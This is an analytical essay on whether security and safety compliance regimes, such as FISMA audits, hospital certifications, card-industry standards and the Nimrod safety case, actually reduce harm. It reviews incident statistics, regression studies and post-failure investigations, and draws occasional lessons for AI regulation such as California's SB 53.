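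The State Department was not among the eight. In fiscal 2022 its inspector general rated it at level 2 both for identifying risks and for detecting attacks. That rating doesn't show that the scanning had failed, because a department can repair everything it scans and still not know everything it owns. The rating also covers far more than Windows computers, and it came eleven years after GAO's audit of iPost, by which time the department had new staff and new systems.

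The overall verdicts are also inconsistent. In fiscal 2021 the Education Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got the same ratings, level 3 in all five functions. Education's inspector general called its programme not effective, while the EPA's called its own agency's programme effective. Both verdicts were within the rules, because an inspector general may consider an agency's mission and resources and accept a level below 4 as effective.

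GAO's *OMB Should Update Inspector General Reporting Guidance to Increase Rating Consistency* (2022) urged OMB to write clearer guidance and replace the two verdicts with a finer scale. OMB refused, partly because it wanted inspectors general to have room to adapt their reviews. That choice is reasonable for one agency's audit, where the details matter more than the label, but it makes the number of agencies rated effective a poor measure of the whole government.

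### When the scores and the ratings disagree

OMB's scores and the inspectors general's ratings can differ widely for the same year. The number of agencies scoring above 90 on OMB's 100-point scale rose from one in fiscal 2022 to twelve in fiscal 2023, when the average among the 23 agencies was 87, OMB reported. The number that inspectors general rated effective did not change.

Security Magazine reported that the number of agencies rated "Managing Risk" overall in OMB's own assessment rose from 33 in fiscal 2017 to 72 in fiscal 2019. During those years, inspectors general rated between five and seven of the large civilian agencies effective. The comparison is loose because the 72 include many small agencies, but again the ratings that agencies could improve by reporting progress changed much faster than the inspectors general's ratings.

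Part of the rise in 2023 was real. CISA had bought 1.2 million licences for software that monitors computers for signs of intrusion, and by the end of the year 76 agencies had such software on at least 80% of the devices they knew about. Some of the money came from a large spending law that Congress passed in 2021. This fits the view that a mandate works when money and staff come with the deadline. Agencies also improved on 18 of the 20 core metrics that inspectors general rate every year, progress that the overall rating of effective or not effective doesn't show.

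In fiscal 2023 CISA, an outside tester, examined some of the government's most important systems and found 349 faults in 37 assessments, or 9.4 per assessment, about the same as the year before. Missing patches were the most common fault for the third year in a row. CISA examines different systems each year, and a determined tester can probably find nine faults almost anywhere, so a flat average is weak evidence of no progress. But it doesn't support the improvement shown in the grades, where the number of agencies scoring above 90 rose from one to twelve.

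### What a rating covered in fiscal 2025

*FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025), from OMB and CIGIE, the inspectors general's council, sets out the 25 metrics that inspectors general had to rate for fiscal 2025. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA’s Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) rated the agency at level 4 on 19 of the 25 and level 4 overall. The EPA had been at level 3 three years earlier, so its rating improved, and its security probably did too.

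The same audit found that the EPA's data loss prevention tool, which is supposed to stop sensitive information from leaving the network, did not block what appeared to be social security and credit card numbers. An agency can evidently have and manage such a tool, earn an effective rating and still let the data out. The auditors checked system-level controls on one sample system, the agency's main network, and did not test for anything above level 4. They published the audit in July 2026, more than nine months after the end of the year it rated.

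The evaluation was still useful. The auditors found the fault because FISMA required them to look, and the EPA agreed to fix it. But the useful part was the finding, which someone who saw only the "level 4" rating would have missed.

NASA reached level 3 in the same year because it followed its policies but lacked measures of whether they worked, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NASA's Information Security Program* (2025). The one-level difference does not show whether NASA's data were less safe than the EPA's. NASA may have had a tool that blocked social security numbers perfectly without having statistics to prove it.

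The Small Business Administration did much worse. It fell below OMB's baseline in nine of ten areas, according to FedScoop's *Auditors find problems with SBA’s information security program*. Six of those areas were at level 2 and three at level 3, while incident response was at level 5, the highest. The low ratings were partly because officials had cancelled the agency's system for managing security compliance without arranging a replacement, which left staff unable to follow some procedures consistently. Equipment inventories also went out of date during a move to another system. The auditors found that the agency did not always require a second proof of identity, such as a code, when people logged in. This was a gap in the defences themselves, which a low rating helped to identify.

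Agencies seem able to keep operating despite repeated failing grades. In fiscal 2025, auditors rated the health department's programme not effective for the sixth year in a row, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. At Veterans Affairs, auditors made 19 recommendations, only two of them new, and the department did not concur, ExecutiveGov reported. The IRS programme was still "not effective" in fiscal 2026 despite some improvements, according to Bracken (2026) in *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*. Six of seven sampled IRS systems had critical flaws that staff had not fixed within the required 30 days, according to O'Bannon (2026) in *IRS Cybersecurity Program Was Not Effective for Fiscal Year 2026, Says Report*.

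These agencies filed their reports and received their evaluations, but six published bad grades in a row were not enough to bring about repairs. Perhaps the health department would have been worse without them, and its size makes every fix slow. Still, the yearly deadline has been far more effective at producing new evaluations than at getting earlier findings fixed.

### Why the incident counts settle nothing

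The obvious way to test these grades is to check whether agencies had fewer security incidents as their grades improved. Agencies must report incidents to CISA, and the totals are public.

| Fiscal year | Incidents reported | Large civilian agencies rated effective (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 77,183 | not comparable |
| 2016 | 30,899 | not comparable |
| 2017 | 35,277 | 5 to 7 |
| 2018 | 31,107 | 5 to 7 |
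| 2019 | 28,581 | 5 |
| 2020 | 30,819 | 7 |
| 2021 | 32,543 | 5 |
| 2022 | 30,659, later corrected to 29,319 | 8 |
| 2023 | 32,211 | 8 |

Reported incidents fell 60% between 2015 and 2016, mostly because the reporting rules changed. Agencies no longer had to report scans, probes and attempted access, or incidents that did not involve computers. A single trend line across those years would therefore overstate the improvement.

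After 2016 the count varies between about 28,000 and 35,000, with no clear relation to the ratings. Small yearly changes are also unreliable. The first figures for 2022 showed a fall of 1,884 from the year before, and OMB later lowered the 2022 count by another 1,340.

A deeper problem is that an agency can report only the incidents that it notices:

incidents reported = incidents that happen × share that staff notice

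Suppose intruders get into an agency's computers 1,000 times in a year and staff notice 30% of the cases. They report 300. The next year the agency installs better monitoring, intrusions fall to 800 and staff notice 60%. They report 480. Intrusions fell by a fifth and the count rose by 60%. If a different agency cut its monitoring staff, intrusions could rise from 1,000 to 1,200 while the share noticed fell from 30% to 20%, and the count would drop from 300 to 240. (The figures are invented.)

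This makes it easy to treat either a rise or a fall in incidents as good news. According to Security Magazine, the government's annual report for fiscal 2019 linked that year's 8% fall to agencies' increasingly mature security programmes, although it warned that the threat had not shrunk. When the count rose by 9.9% in fiscal 2023, agencies attributed the rise mainly to better detection, more automation and training, and changes in how they tracked events. Both explanations may be right. But if a fall and a rise both count as evidence that a programme is working, the number of incidents cannot provide assurance.

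The totals also combine very different kinds of incident. The largest category in fiscal 2023, with 12,261 incidents, was "improper usage", meaning that authorised users broke the rules. Reports of attacks by email more than doubled, from 3,011 to 6,198, while incidents of other or unknown origin fell from 11,144 to 5,687. Some of the new email attacks may be ones that staff would have filed as unknown a year earlier. Nearly all incidents were minor or negligible, and the totals count a lost phone the same as the theft of millions of records in the 2015 breach of the government's personnel office.

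Serious incidents might make a better outcome measure. Better monitoring should distort their count less, because a big theft is harder to overlook than a suspicious email. Civilian agencies reported 3 major incidents in fiscal 2022, and agencies reported 11 in fiscal 2023, when inspectors general rated the same number of agencies effective as before. These numbers are too small to show a trend, and agencies decide for themselves what counts as major.

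The government could also estimate the share of intrusions that staff notice. If red teams broke in 50 times and staff caught them 30 times, staff are probably catching about 60% of real intruders, and 480 reports would suggest roughly 800 intrusions. The true number would be higher if skilled attackers hide better than testers do, as they may. Red teams tested only 5% of systems in 2022, too few to make this correction across the government. California will face the same difficulty when it counts the AI safety incidents that developers report under SB 53. A rise in the first few years could mean that models have become more dangerous or that companies have started looking for incidents.

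Researchers have run regressions on FISMA scores to compare agencies within the same year, which avoids distortion from changes in reporting rules. These comparisons still do not account for differences in how well agencies detect intrusions.

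## Statistical studies linking compliance to harm

A regression across organisations can show whether those that complied best had the fewest incidents, which a count for the whole government cannot. Suppose a researcher knows the compliance score, staff, budget and number of incidents of each of 200 organisations. The regression finds the weights on score, staff and budget that best predict incidents. The weight on the score estimates the difference in incidents between two organisations of the same size and budget whose scores differ by one point. But this compares different organisations, so raising one organisation's score might not change its incidents by the same amount.

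### How a useless certificate can look effective

Well-run organisations tend to comply more, which can make compliance look more useful than it is. In a hypothetical group of 100 well-funded and 100 poor hospitals, 80 of the well-funded hospitals and 20 of the poor ones hold a security certificate that has no effect. Each year 10% of the well-funded hospitals and 30% of the poor ones have a data breach, with or without the certificate. Breaches therefore occur at 14 of the 100 certified hospitals (8 well-funded and 6 poor) and 26 of the 100 uncertified ones (2 well-funded and 24 poor). The certificate appears to cut breaches by almost half.

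A regression that included funding would correctly estimate the certificate's effect as zero. But a regression can include only what someone has measured, and nobody has measured how much a hospital's director cares about security. Researchers with several years of data can partly solve this by using fixed effects, a method that compares each organisation only with itself in other years. This removes the influence of any trait that stays the same, even if nobody measured it. Traits that change along with the score can still bias the result. A new head of security might tidy up the paperwork and replace the old servers in the same year, and the paperwork's estimated effect would then include some of the benefit of the new servers.

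Counts of harm can also mislead. As with the federal incident totals, an organisation that looks harder finds more harm, so a regression can miss a real benefit of compliance. Supervision can also change what organisations report. According to *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention plans, better monitoring by regulators could raise or lower reported pollution, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

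Finally, attackers prefer some victims to others. In *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches*, hospitals that had a breach spent about three times as much on health IT equipment and software as hospitals that never had one ($32.4 million against $10.8 million), and 61% of the breached hospitals were teaching hospitals, against 7% of the others. Large teaching hospitals hold more records worth stealing, and they probably have more staff to notice a theft. A regression that doesn't account for these differences could make IT spending look like a cause of breaches.

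### Old systems and inspector general scores

In *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, Pang and Tanriverdi (2017) ran a regression on FISMA reports covering 24 large agencies from fiscal 2012 to 2015, a total of 96 yearly observations. Agencies reported an average of 1,964 incidents a year, ranging from 3 to 11,263.

Their main question was whether old computer systems are more dangerous. Some officials believed in "security by antiquity", the idea that today's hackers cannot make sense of decades-old code. On the other side was the 2015 theft from the government's personnel office, where the database ran on a 30-year-old system too outdated to encrypt the records. Pang and Tanriverdi calculated the share of each agency's IT spending over the previous five years that went to new systems instead of maintenance. The average was 23%. In simplified form, their result was:

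log(incidents) = −0.052 × share spent on new systems + other factors

The other factors include staff, budget, security spending and fixed effects for each agency and year. Because the equation uses logarithms, each extra percentage point is associated with a proportional fall in incidents of 1 − e^(−0.052), or about 5%. An agency with 2,000 incidents that raised its share from 20% to 25% would expect about 1,540. The revised version of the paper, *Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks*, reports a figure of 5.6%. The result also held when the researchers measured spending over three or seven years, and when they used a model designed for counts.

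FedScoop's *Legacy IT makes federal agencies less secure, study says* quotes Pang as saying, "We're trying to show not just correlation, but causality." The study does address the simplest objection, that incidents drove the spending, since this year's incidents cannot change the previous five years' spending. However, one of its results suggests that something besides new systems contributed to the correlation. Each extra point of spending also went with about 7% fewer "non-cyber" incidents, in which staff mishandle paper documents. Replacing paper forms with software might explain some of that, but it seems at least as likely that agencies able to modernise were becoming better managed in general or changing how they reported incidents.

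The researchers also used data from outside the agencies, collected by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which gathers reports of lost or stolen personal data from the news media, law enforcement and other public sources. In that data, an extra point of spending on new systems was associated with about 1% fewer breaches from 2011 onwards, and with almost no change before then. These breaches are rare, about one per agency every three years, so the 1% and the 5% are not strictly comparable, but the direction is the same.

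The study's measure of compliance is a score from 0 to 100 that inspectors general gave each agency's security programme after answering 91 questions in ten areas. Scores ranged from 19 to 99, with an average of 74. On its own, the score had only a weak link to the total number of incidents. A score ten points higher was associated with about 8% fewer incidents, but the estimate was only about twice its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) and passed only a lenient statistical test in this study. The 8% applies to an agency that spends nothing on new systems, because the effect of the score varies with spending in the model.

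The link was clearer for some kinds of incident. Agencies with higher scores reported less unauthorised access, phishing and malicious software, and fewer lost or stolen devices. But they reported slightly more violations of data-handling policy, perhaps because stricter agencies catch more of them.

Pang and Tanriverdi put more weight on a combined effect, in which good governance reduces the risk from old systems. They found it in three of nine incident counts: attacks that flood a website with traffic, unauthorised access, and lost or stolen equipment. They did not find it in the total. They concluded that an agency without money for new systems could improve its controls instead. The advice is sensible, but three results out of nine give it only modest support, and in the abstract of the revised paper they recommend modernising and moving to the cloud without mentioning governance scores.

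Incidents might also lower the scores. An inspector general who hears in March that staff have lost forty laptops will probably give the agency a lower score in September. The regression would then link low scores to many lost laptops even if better controls had prevented no losses.

### How a model sorted hospitals into symbolic and substantive

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) tried to infer from hospitals' records whether their security was only for show, since hospitals are unlikely to admit this in a survey. Their paper, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, uses data on over 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013, including 938 breaches, the number of security products each hospital used (up to ten, such as firewalls and encryption), and traits such as size and age.

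They analysed these records with a growth mixture model, which works in two steps:

1. The model assumes that hospitals belong to two hidden groups, each with its own curve for the chance of a breach from year to year. It adjusts the curves, and each hospital's probability of belonging to each group, until they fit the recorded breaches as well as possible.
2. The researchers then check whether membership of a group goes with particular traits.

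The first step does not establish what the groups mean. The researchers named them by drawing on the theory of symbolic adoption that Meyer and Rowan began. They called the group whose breaches rose steeply symbolic, and the group whose breach rate stayed fairly flat after 2006 substantive. They had predicted seven traits of hospitals that adopt technology for appearance's sake, and six of the predictions held. The symbolic group contained more hospitals that were small, old, for-profit, religious, slow to adopt new technology, or members of small hospital chains. The researchers had also expected teaching hospitals to be symbolic, but found the opposite.

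In 2005 the two groups had about the same chance of a breach. By 2009 the symbolic group's chance was 9 percentage points higher, and by 2013 it was 38 points higher. This gap is weak evidence against symbolic compliance because the model used the breaches to form the groups. Earlier researchers used a similar method to sort young men into groups with few, some and many convictions, so the third group would necessarily have the most convictions.

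The independent evidence is therefore the match between the groups and the traits. That match fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. For example, a small, old hospital may take security seriously and have no money for it. Angst and colleagues did not observe whether staff followed security procedures, so "symbolic" is only a reasonable guess about why those hospitals had more breaches.

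The breach counts also suggest that the symbolic group was small. Only 121 hospitals had a recorded breach in 2013, so if each symbolic hospital had at least a 38% chance of one, there could be at most about 320 symbolic hospitals (121 ÷ 0.38), or one in twenty. For-profit hospitals had about 80 times the odds of belonging to the group, although that estimate is very imprecise, so most of the group was probably for-profit.

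The way the researchers counted breaches may have helped produce this result. If a hospital chain had a breach, they recorded one for every hospital in the chain, because most hospitals share a patient database with the rest of their chain. This gave 515 breached hospitals for 2005 to 2010, while an earlier study using the same databases had found 234. A single break-in at a for-profit chain could therefore add dozens of for-profit hospitals to the count. However, hospitals in small chains were more likely to end up in the symbolic group, which this explanation would not predict.

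The study's most surprising result concerns the security products. Across all hospitals, those with more products had more breaches, and the researchers' checks on timing gave little sign that breaches were simply causing the purchases. The abstract concludes that symbolic adoption makes security spending less effective, and the main support is that the link between products and breaches grew faster in the symbolic group. But that link started lower there. The published coefficients give the factor by which one extra product multiplied a hospital's odds of a breach in 2013, eight years after the start:

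Substantive hospitals: e^(0.38 + 8 × 0.02) ≈ 1.7

Symbolic hospitals: e^(−0.12 + 8 × 0.06) ≈ 1.4

By this calculation, each additional product was associated with more breaches in both groups, with a larger increase at the substantive hospitals. Firewalls themselves are unlikely to cause break-ins. Hospitals with more to protect probably buy more products and notice more intrusions, and Angst and colleagues suggest that publicity about new security systems may attract hackers. The number of products a hospital owns is a poor measure of its safety, and a rule that counted them would reward purchases rather than safety.

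### Compliance helped the hospitals that were furthest behind

To separate cause from effect, Kwon and Johnson (2013), in *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance*, used data from 243 hospitals and estimated two equations together, one for the effect of compliance on breaches and one for the effect of breaches on compliance. They distinguished hospitals with mature security operations from those without.

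Among the immature hospitals, better compliance significantly improved actual security, and breaches had no effect on compliance. Among the mature hospitals, breaches lowered compliance, but compliance had no effect on security. A regression on mature organisations that ignored the effect of breaches on compliance could therefore wrongly suggest that compliance prevents breaches. The inspector general scores may have this problem.

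The split supports the defenders of deadlines, who argue that a mandate does most for organisations that would otherwise do nothing. It also implies that the same mandate will look useless in a study of well-run organisations. However, the study measured perceived compliance, and hospitals with weak security may misjudge their compliance. According to Kroll (2014), the consultancy whose hospital surveys supplied the data, the two researchers found that hospitals got much more from their security spending if they kept a security plan and updated it regularly. This is plausible, because updating a plan forces someone to look at the network again.

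Johnson's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* summarises Kwon and Johnson's work on when hospitals invest in security, which covered 2,386 hospitals over five years. Hospitals that invested before any breach had fewer failures than those that invested in response to one. Outside pressure weakened the benefit, though, which suggests that voluntary spending does more good than spending to satisfy a regulator.

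A federal programme that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records shows that the apparent effect of compliance can depend on when it is measured. To qualify, hospitals had to attest that they met certain standards. Hospitals that attested to the first stage soon had fewer breaches by outsiders than similar hospitals that did not, but they improved no further the following year. Their accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Attestation had no link with deliberate breaches by insiders. A study that stopped after a year would have suggested that attestation reduced outside breaches but increased accidental ones, while one that started a year later could have found no further drop in outside breaches and a fall in accidental ones.

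The national total still grew. Subramanian, Sengupta and Xu (2024), in *Patient Health Record Protection Beyond the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act*, judge that federal and state rules have not effectively reduced the number or impact of health data breaches. They may be right, but a rising total cannot establish this, because hospitals now keep far more of their records on computers and the total might have risen faster without the rules.

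### Planning rules and people in charge

Rules outside cybersecurity give a better test, because researchers can sometimes compare places that had a rule with places that did not. In the 1990s, 14 US states required factories that used toxic chemicals to review their production processes and write their own goals and procedures for reducing risk, without prescribing a method or target. California's SB 53 similarly requires AI developers to write their own safety frameworks.

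Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used data on just over 31,000 factories to compare those under these laws with those elsewhere. Factories under the laws had larger falls in the total weight of toxic chemicals they released. They were also more likely to change their processes to produce less waste, which suggests that the plans changed what happened in the factory.

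A factory could not choose whether its state passed such a law, so volunteering by careful companies cannot alone explain the result. States that pass these laws may still differ from the rest, for example in having more diligent inspectors. The release figures come from the factories' own reports to a federal inventory, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting rather than lower releases. The gains may not last either. A company will find the easiest savings in its first review, such as a leaking valve or a solvent it no longer needs, and may find very little in its fifth. An AI developer that has to review its safety framework every year could run into the same problem.

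Employers have adopted many different diversity programmes, so research on them shows which parts of a compliance effort matter. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Erin Kelly, 2006) combined federal data on the workforces of 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 with a survey of their employment practices. Its outcome measure was the share of managers who were white women, black women or black men, which is harder to embellish than a self-assessment because it counts people in jobs.

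Diversity training and diversity ratings in managers' performance reviews had the least effect on who became a manager. Mentoring and networking programmes had modest effects. The broadest gains came where employers made particular people, such as a committee or dedicated staff, responsible for progress. The other programmes also worked better in those workplaces.

Employers chose these practices, so those that put someone in charge may have cared most. But that is less likely to explain the difference between practices, because an employer that pays for training presumably wants to look committed too. Employers under federal affirmative-action rules, which typically assign responsibility for diversity, also got more from some of their programmes. A mandate to put someone in charge may therefore do more than a mandate for another training course, provided that the person has some power.

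### Which features went with less harm

| Feature of compliance | What went with it | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on new systems, per percentage point (Pang and Tanriverdi) | About 5% fewer reported incidents | Incidents involving paper fell too |
| Inspector general score, per ten points (Pang and Tanriverdi) | About 8% fewer incidents, a weak result | Inspectors may mark agencies down after incidents |
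| One more security product (Angst and colleagues) | More breaches in both groups of hospitals | Hospitals with more to protect buy more products |
| Better compliance at immature hospitals (Kwon and Johnson) | Better actual security; no effect at mature hospitals | The study used perceived compliance |
| A legal duty to write a pollution plan (Bennear) | Larger falls in toxic releases | Factories report their own releases |
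| People responsible for results (Kalev and colleagues) | The broadest gains in who became a manager | Employers chose their own practices |

The features with better results mostly changed how an organisation worked, by replacing an old system, redesigning a production process or putting someone in charge of a result. General scores were only weakly linked to harm, and owning more products was linked to more harm, not less. The two federal figures are not directly comparable, because an extra point on an inspector general's score may cost an agency almost nothing, while an extra percentage point of a billion-dollar IT budget costs $10 million.

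A similar study of AI would need a count of incidents for each company, and California began requiring developers to report theirs only in January 2026. It would also need far more incidents than a handful of large developers are likely to report. Suppose developers with good compliance records had 80 incidents in a year, and an equal number of otherwise similar developers with poor records had 100. If compliance made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in seven.

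## Investigations of failures that followed an audit

After a disaster at an audited organisation, investigators compare the earlier audit reports with what happened to find out what went wrong. Statistics on whether audited organisations suffer less harm can't explain these individual failures.

When people say an audit failed, they may mean any of three things. The auditors may have examined the right area and missed a weakness in it. They may have reported the weakness to managers who did nothing. Or the audit may never have covered it, as when an auditor under New York City's hiring law reports impact ratios by sex and race, and the tool turns out to reject older applicants. Better auditors would miss fewer weaknesses, but they can't force managers to act on a finding, and they can't widen the rule that sets what they check.

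### Warnings at the personnel office

In 2014 and early 2015, intruders took almost 21.5 million background investigation records, more than four million personnel files and about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). These figures come from the employees' complaints, as described in FindLaw's copy of *In re: U.S. Office of Personnel Management Data Security Breach Litigation* (2019). The appeals court took the allegations as true because it was deciding whether the employees could sue.

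OPM's inspector general had audited the agency's security every year, as FISMA requires. Esser (2015), who led those audits, told Congress in *Statement of Michael R. Esser* that some of the problems dated back to fiscal 2007, when the auditors found that OPM lacked security policies. Two years later, they also reported that nobody was in charge of security. Each office looked after its own systems, often using staff who had no security background and also held another full-time job.

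The most important finding was that 99% of OPM's users still needed only a password to log in when the intruder arrived in May 2014 (Nextgov, *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012*, 2016). OMB had told agencies to require a smart card as well as a password on all their systems by October 2011. The intruder logged in with credentials stolen from a contractor and stayed for nearly a year, SecurityWeek reported. By the end of September 2014, more than 95% of OPM's workstations required a card to reach the network, but none of its 47 major applications did, so a progress report could have accurately given either figure.

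House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the committee's Republican staff, called the breach preventable and blamed OPM's leaders for not heeding their inspector general. The staff concluded that the card requirement for remote logins, which OPM adopted in early 2015, would have ended the intruder's access, Krebs on Security (2016) reported. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) disputed the report and pointed to inadequate requirements for government contractors. Both explanations can be true, because the intruder used a contractor's password, which would not have been enough to log in if a card had also been required.

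OPM defended itself by saying that its systems were too old for modern protection. Its inspector general, McFarland (2015), replied in *Statement of the Honorable Patrick E. McFarland* that some of the breached systems ran on modern software and could have had encryption.

In fiscal 2014, 21 OPM systems were due for a new authority to operate, or authorisation, and OPM missed the deadline for 11 of them. Two of the 11 hosted over 65% of the systems that OPM ran itself, and another two belonged to the unit that handled background investigations. (The inspector general's own office co-owned one.) The most drastic recommendation in the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Management Act Audit FY 2014* (2014) was that the director consider shutting down systems without a valid authorisation, but OPM shut down none of them.

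A shutdown probably would not have prevented most of the damage. The intruder copied the background files in July and August 2014, and the auditors did not publish their report until 12 November. A shutdown might have protected the personnel records, stolen in December, and the fingerprints, stolen early the next year, but only if they were on the systems being shut down. A fresh authorisation would not by itself have stopped someone with a working password either. Still, M-25-21 relies on the same threat, that an agency will switch off AI that lacks the required safeguards. OPM's response is a reason to doubt that agencies will do this to a system they depend on.

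In April 2015 OPM's chief information officer signed a memo extending the old authorisations of all 11 systems, and Congress then heard that the systems were authorised. Nobody had assessed the risks and controls of each system, which McFarland pointed out was the purpose of authorisation. He also pointed out that OMB did not accept extensions as valid.

After the breach, OPM's backlog of major systems without authorisation grew to as many as 23, according to the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* for fiscal 2015. OPM then ran a "sprint" to catch up. Auditors found that the sprint's assessors did not have enough accurate information to judge the risks, according to GovConWire's *2 Years After Massive Data Breach, OPM Still Has IT Vulnerabilities* (2017). The same auditors noted that a system without an authorisation is not necessarily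 insecure, and the sprint suggests that a completed authorisation is weak evidence of security.

OPM has since largely closed the gap that the intruder used, because ordinary users now log in with strong multi-factor authentication. But the OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) rated the agency at level 2 of 5. It counted over 740 security controls, across 35 systems, that OPM met only partly or not at all, and the agency's list of planned repairs had 208 open items.

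The auditors had also reported some reassuring findings. They dropped their concern about authorisations in fiscal 2012, after two years of improvement. In the November 2014 report they moved OPM's security management from their most serious category of weakness to a milder one, partly because the agency had approved and funded new posts. But the same report put the lapsed authorisations back in the most serious category. The intruder was in the network at the time, and OPM did not discover this until April 2015.

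Fatal accidents have followed unheeded warnings in heavy industry too. Before the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people and injured 180, auditors had reported poor awareness of hazards and no early warning system, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers' *ISC Safety Lore No 13*. Managers had also received internal studies documenting more than 80 leaks of flammable hydrocarbons in 2000 and 2001.

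### A certificate for card data

Companies that handle card payments must meet a security standard written by the card industry, and many have to pass a yearly assessment by an approved outside firm. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed payments for US shops and restaurants, passed this assessment for several years. In 2008 it suffered one of the largest thefts of card data up to that time.

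Heartland's chief executive, Robert Carr, said in 2010 that the company's assessors had not identified the flaw that led to its breach, according to *Information Security Trust and Outcomes* (Stiles, 2018). Carr still thought the standard useful as a minimum.

The intruders entered through a flaw in a web form on Heartland's corporate network, then reached the network that handled card payments. It is unclear whether the assessors missed the flaw or were not required to look for it. The standard concentrates on systems that store, process or transmit card numbers, and a company can keep the rest of its network out of the assessment by separating it from those systems. If the assessors accepted that separation without testing it, they missed something within their scope. If they tested it properly and the intruders found another way through, the weakness was outside the area they were required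 to examine.

Visa, however, removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies after the breach, and one of its executives said that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of a breach. This is weaker support for the standard than it sounds, because lapses are also common at companies that haven't been breached. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found in 2011 that only 11% were fully compliant at an interim check. By 2017 the figure was 55%, so an investigator who picked a company at random would still have had a 45% chance of finding a lapse. Investigators search much more thoroughly after a breach, so they will nearly always find one.

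This defence also makes the standard impossible to fault, because any certified company that is breached can be said not to have been compliant. The Verizon figures support part of the defence, since they show that companies let their controls slip between assessments. But customers see only the certificate, which provides little assurance if it may have stopped being true a month after it was issued.

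Equifax, one of the three main US credit reporting agencies, advertised more certificates than Heartland. When intruders stole the financial profiles of over 145 million people in 2017, its website listed two widely used security certifications and an authority to operate under FISMA's standards. Outside assessors had checked hundreds of controls before granting them. The intruders got in through a known type of weakness in the software behind a consumer web application.

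A certificate of this kind covers only the systems it names, so a customer would have to read the fine print to learn whether it covered that application. AI companies hold the same kinds of certificate, which may show a buyer that the company manages its passwords well but not whether its model is safe for screening patients.

### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a document that sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Between 2001 and 2005, BAE Systems prepared one for the RAF's Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. The work was for a project team at the UK Ministry of Defence, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died.

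Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer the government asked to investigate, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. The safety case was meant to identify dangers such as fire, and its list of hazards included the duct. The project team then classed the risk as tolerable.

BAE presented the Nimrod safety case as finished with about 40% of the hazards still "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and QinetiQ signed it off without having read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. People who believed this had little reason to look for evidence against it, and the safety case became a paperwork exercise. An agency that has run a fraud detector for five years without complaints could easily reason the same way.

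Haddon-Cave thought that a competent safety case would have found the danger and prevented the loss. His claim is stronger than most of its kind because the duct was already on the list and only needed a proper assessment. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have them written closer to the people who operate the equipment, and rename them "risk cases", so that their authors would look for danger instead of reassurance.

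The Nimrod case also shows that an independent reviewer is not enough. M-25-21 requires someone outside the development team to review each impact assessment, but a reviewer can sign an assessment without reading it, and no one could tell from the form.

### What auditors ask organisations to fix

These five cases might be unusual. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 major accident reports for statements about what an audit could have done but did not. They found nine such failures and sorted them into four groups:

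- auditors misjudged how serious a threat was;
- known problems got worse and the audits did not lead to timely action;
- people were confused about what the audit was for and what it covered;
- auditors concentrated on paperwork instead of critical hazards, or missed a threat while praising the organisation.

The last group includes what the researchers call "failing silently". OPM's auditors at least told everyone that something was wrong. The Nimrod safety case led the RAF to believe the aircraft was safe, which was arguably worse than having no safety case because it gave people a reason to stop looking for problems.

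The study describes what investigators believe audits should have done, but investigators work after the failure, when it is obvious which audit findings mattered. OPM's managers had 29 recommendations to consider in November 2014, and the one about smart cards was the eleventh and last item in the summary.

Hutchinson and his co-authors avoided part of this problem in another paper, *Audit Masquerade*, by starting from audits instead of accidents. They examined 327 corrective actions, the changes that auditors tell an organisation to make. Discussing the results on the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson described some audits as very poorly suited to exploring day-to-day work and operational risk. Asked whether audits improve the safety of work, he answered, "Possibly, but it depends." The episode's notes list a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety.

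A corrective action that changes only a document can still be useful. If an auditor has a company rewrite its procedure for isolating a live cable, and electricians follow the new version, the change may save a life. Counting the actions that concern documents therefore gives only an upper limit on how much of the auditors' effort was wasted.

Stiles also followed one unnamed company, which he had not chosen because of a disaster, as FISMA's list of security controls changed from good practice to a legal requirement. He compared the formal assessments with other evidence, such as penetration tests, in which hired testers try to break in. The outside assessors overstated the importance of isolated controls and failed to highlight broader risks. This is only one company, but the result fits the complaint that auditors check what is easy to check.

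### How a useful audit can look useless

Accident investigators study only sites where something went wrong, not sites where an audit prevented an accident, so even a complete collection of their reports cannot show how often audits work.

Suppose there are 3,000 factories, and an audit halves the yearly risk of a serious accident from 2% to 1%.

| Factories | Number | Risk per year | Expected accidents |
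|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Not audited | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |

Without any audits there would be 60 accidents (3,000 × 2%) instead of 40, so the audits prevent 20. But because half of the 40 accidents happen at audited factories, a journalist could truthfully write that half of all accidents follow an audit, and most readers would wrongly conclude that audits are worthless.

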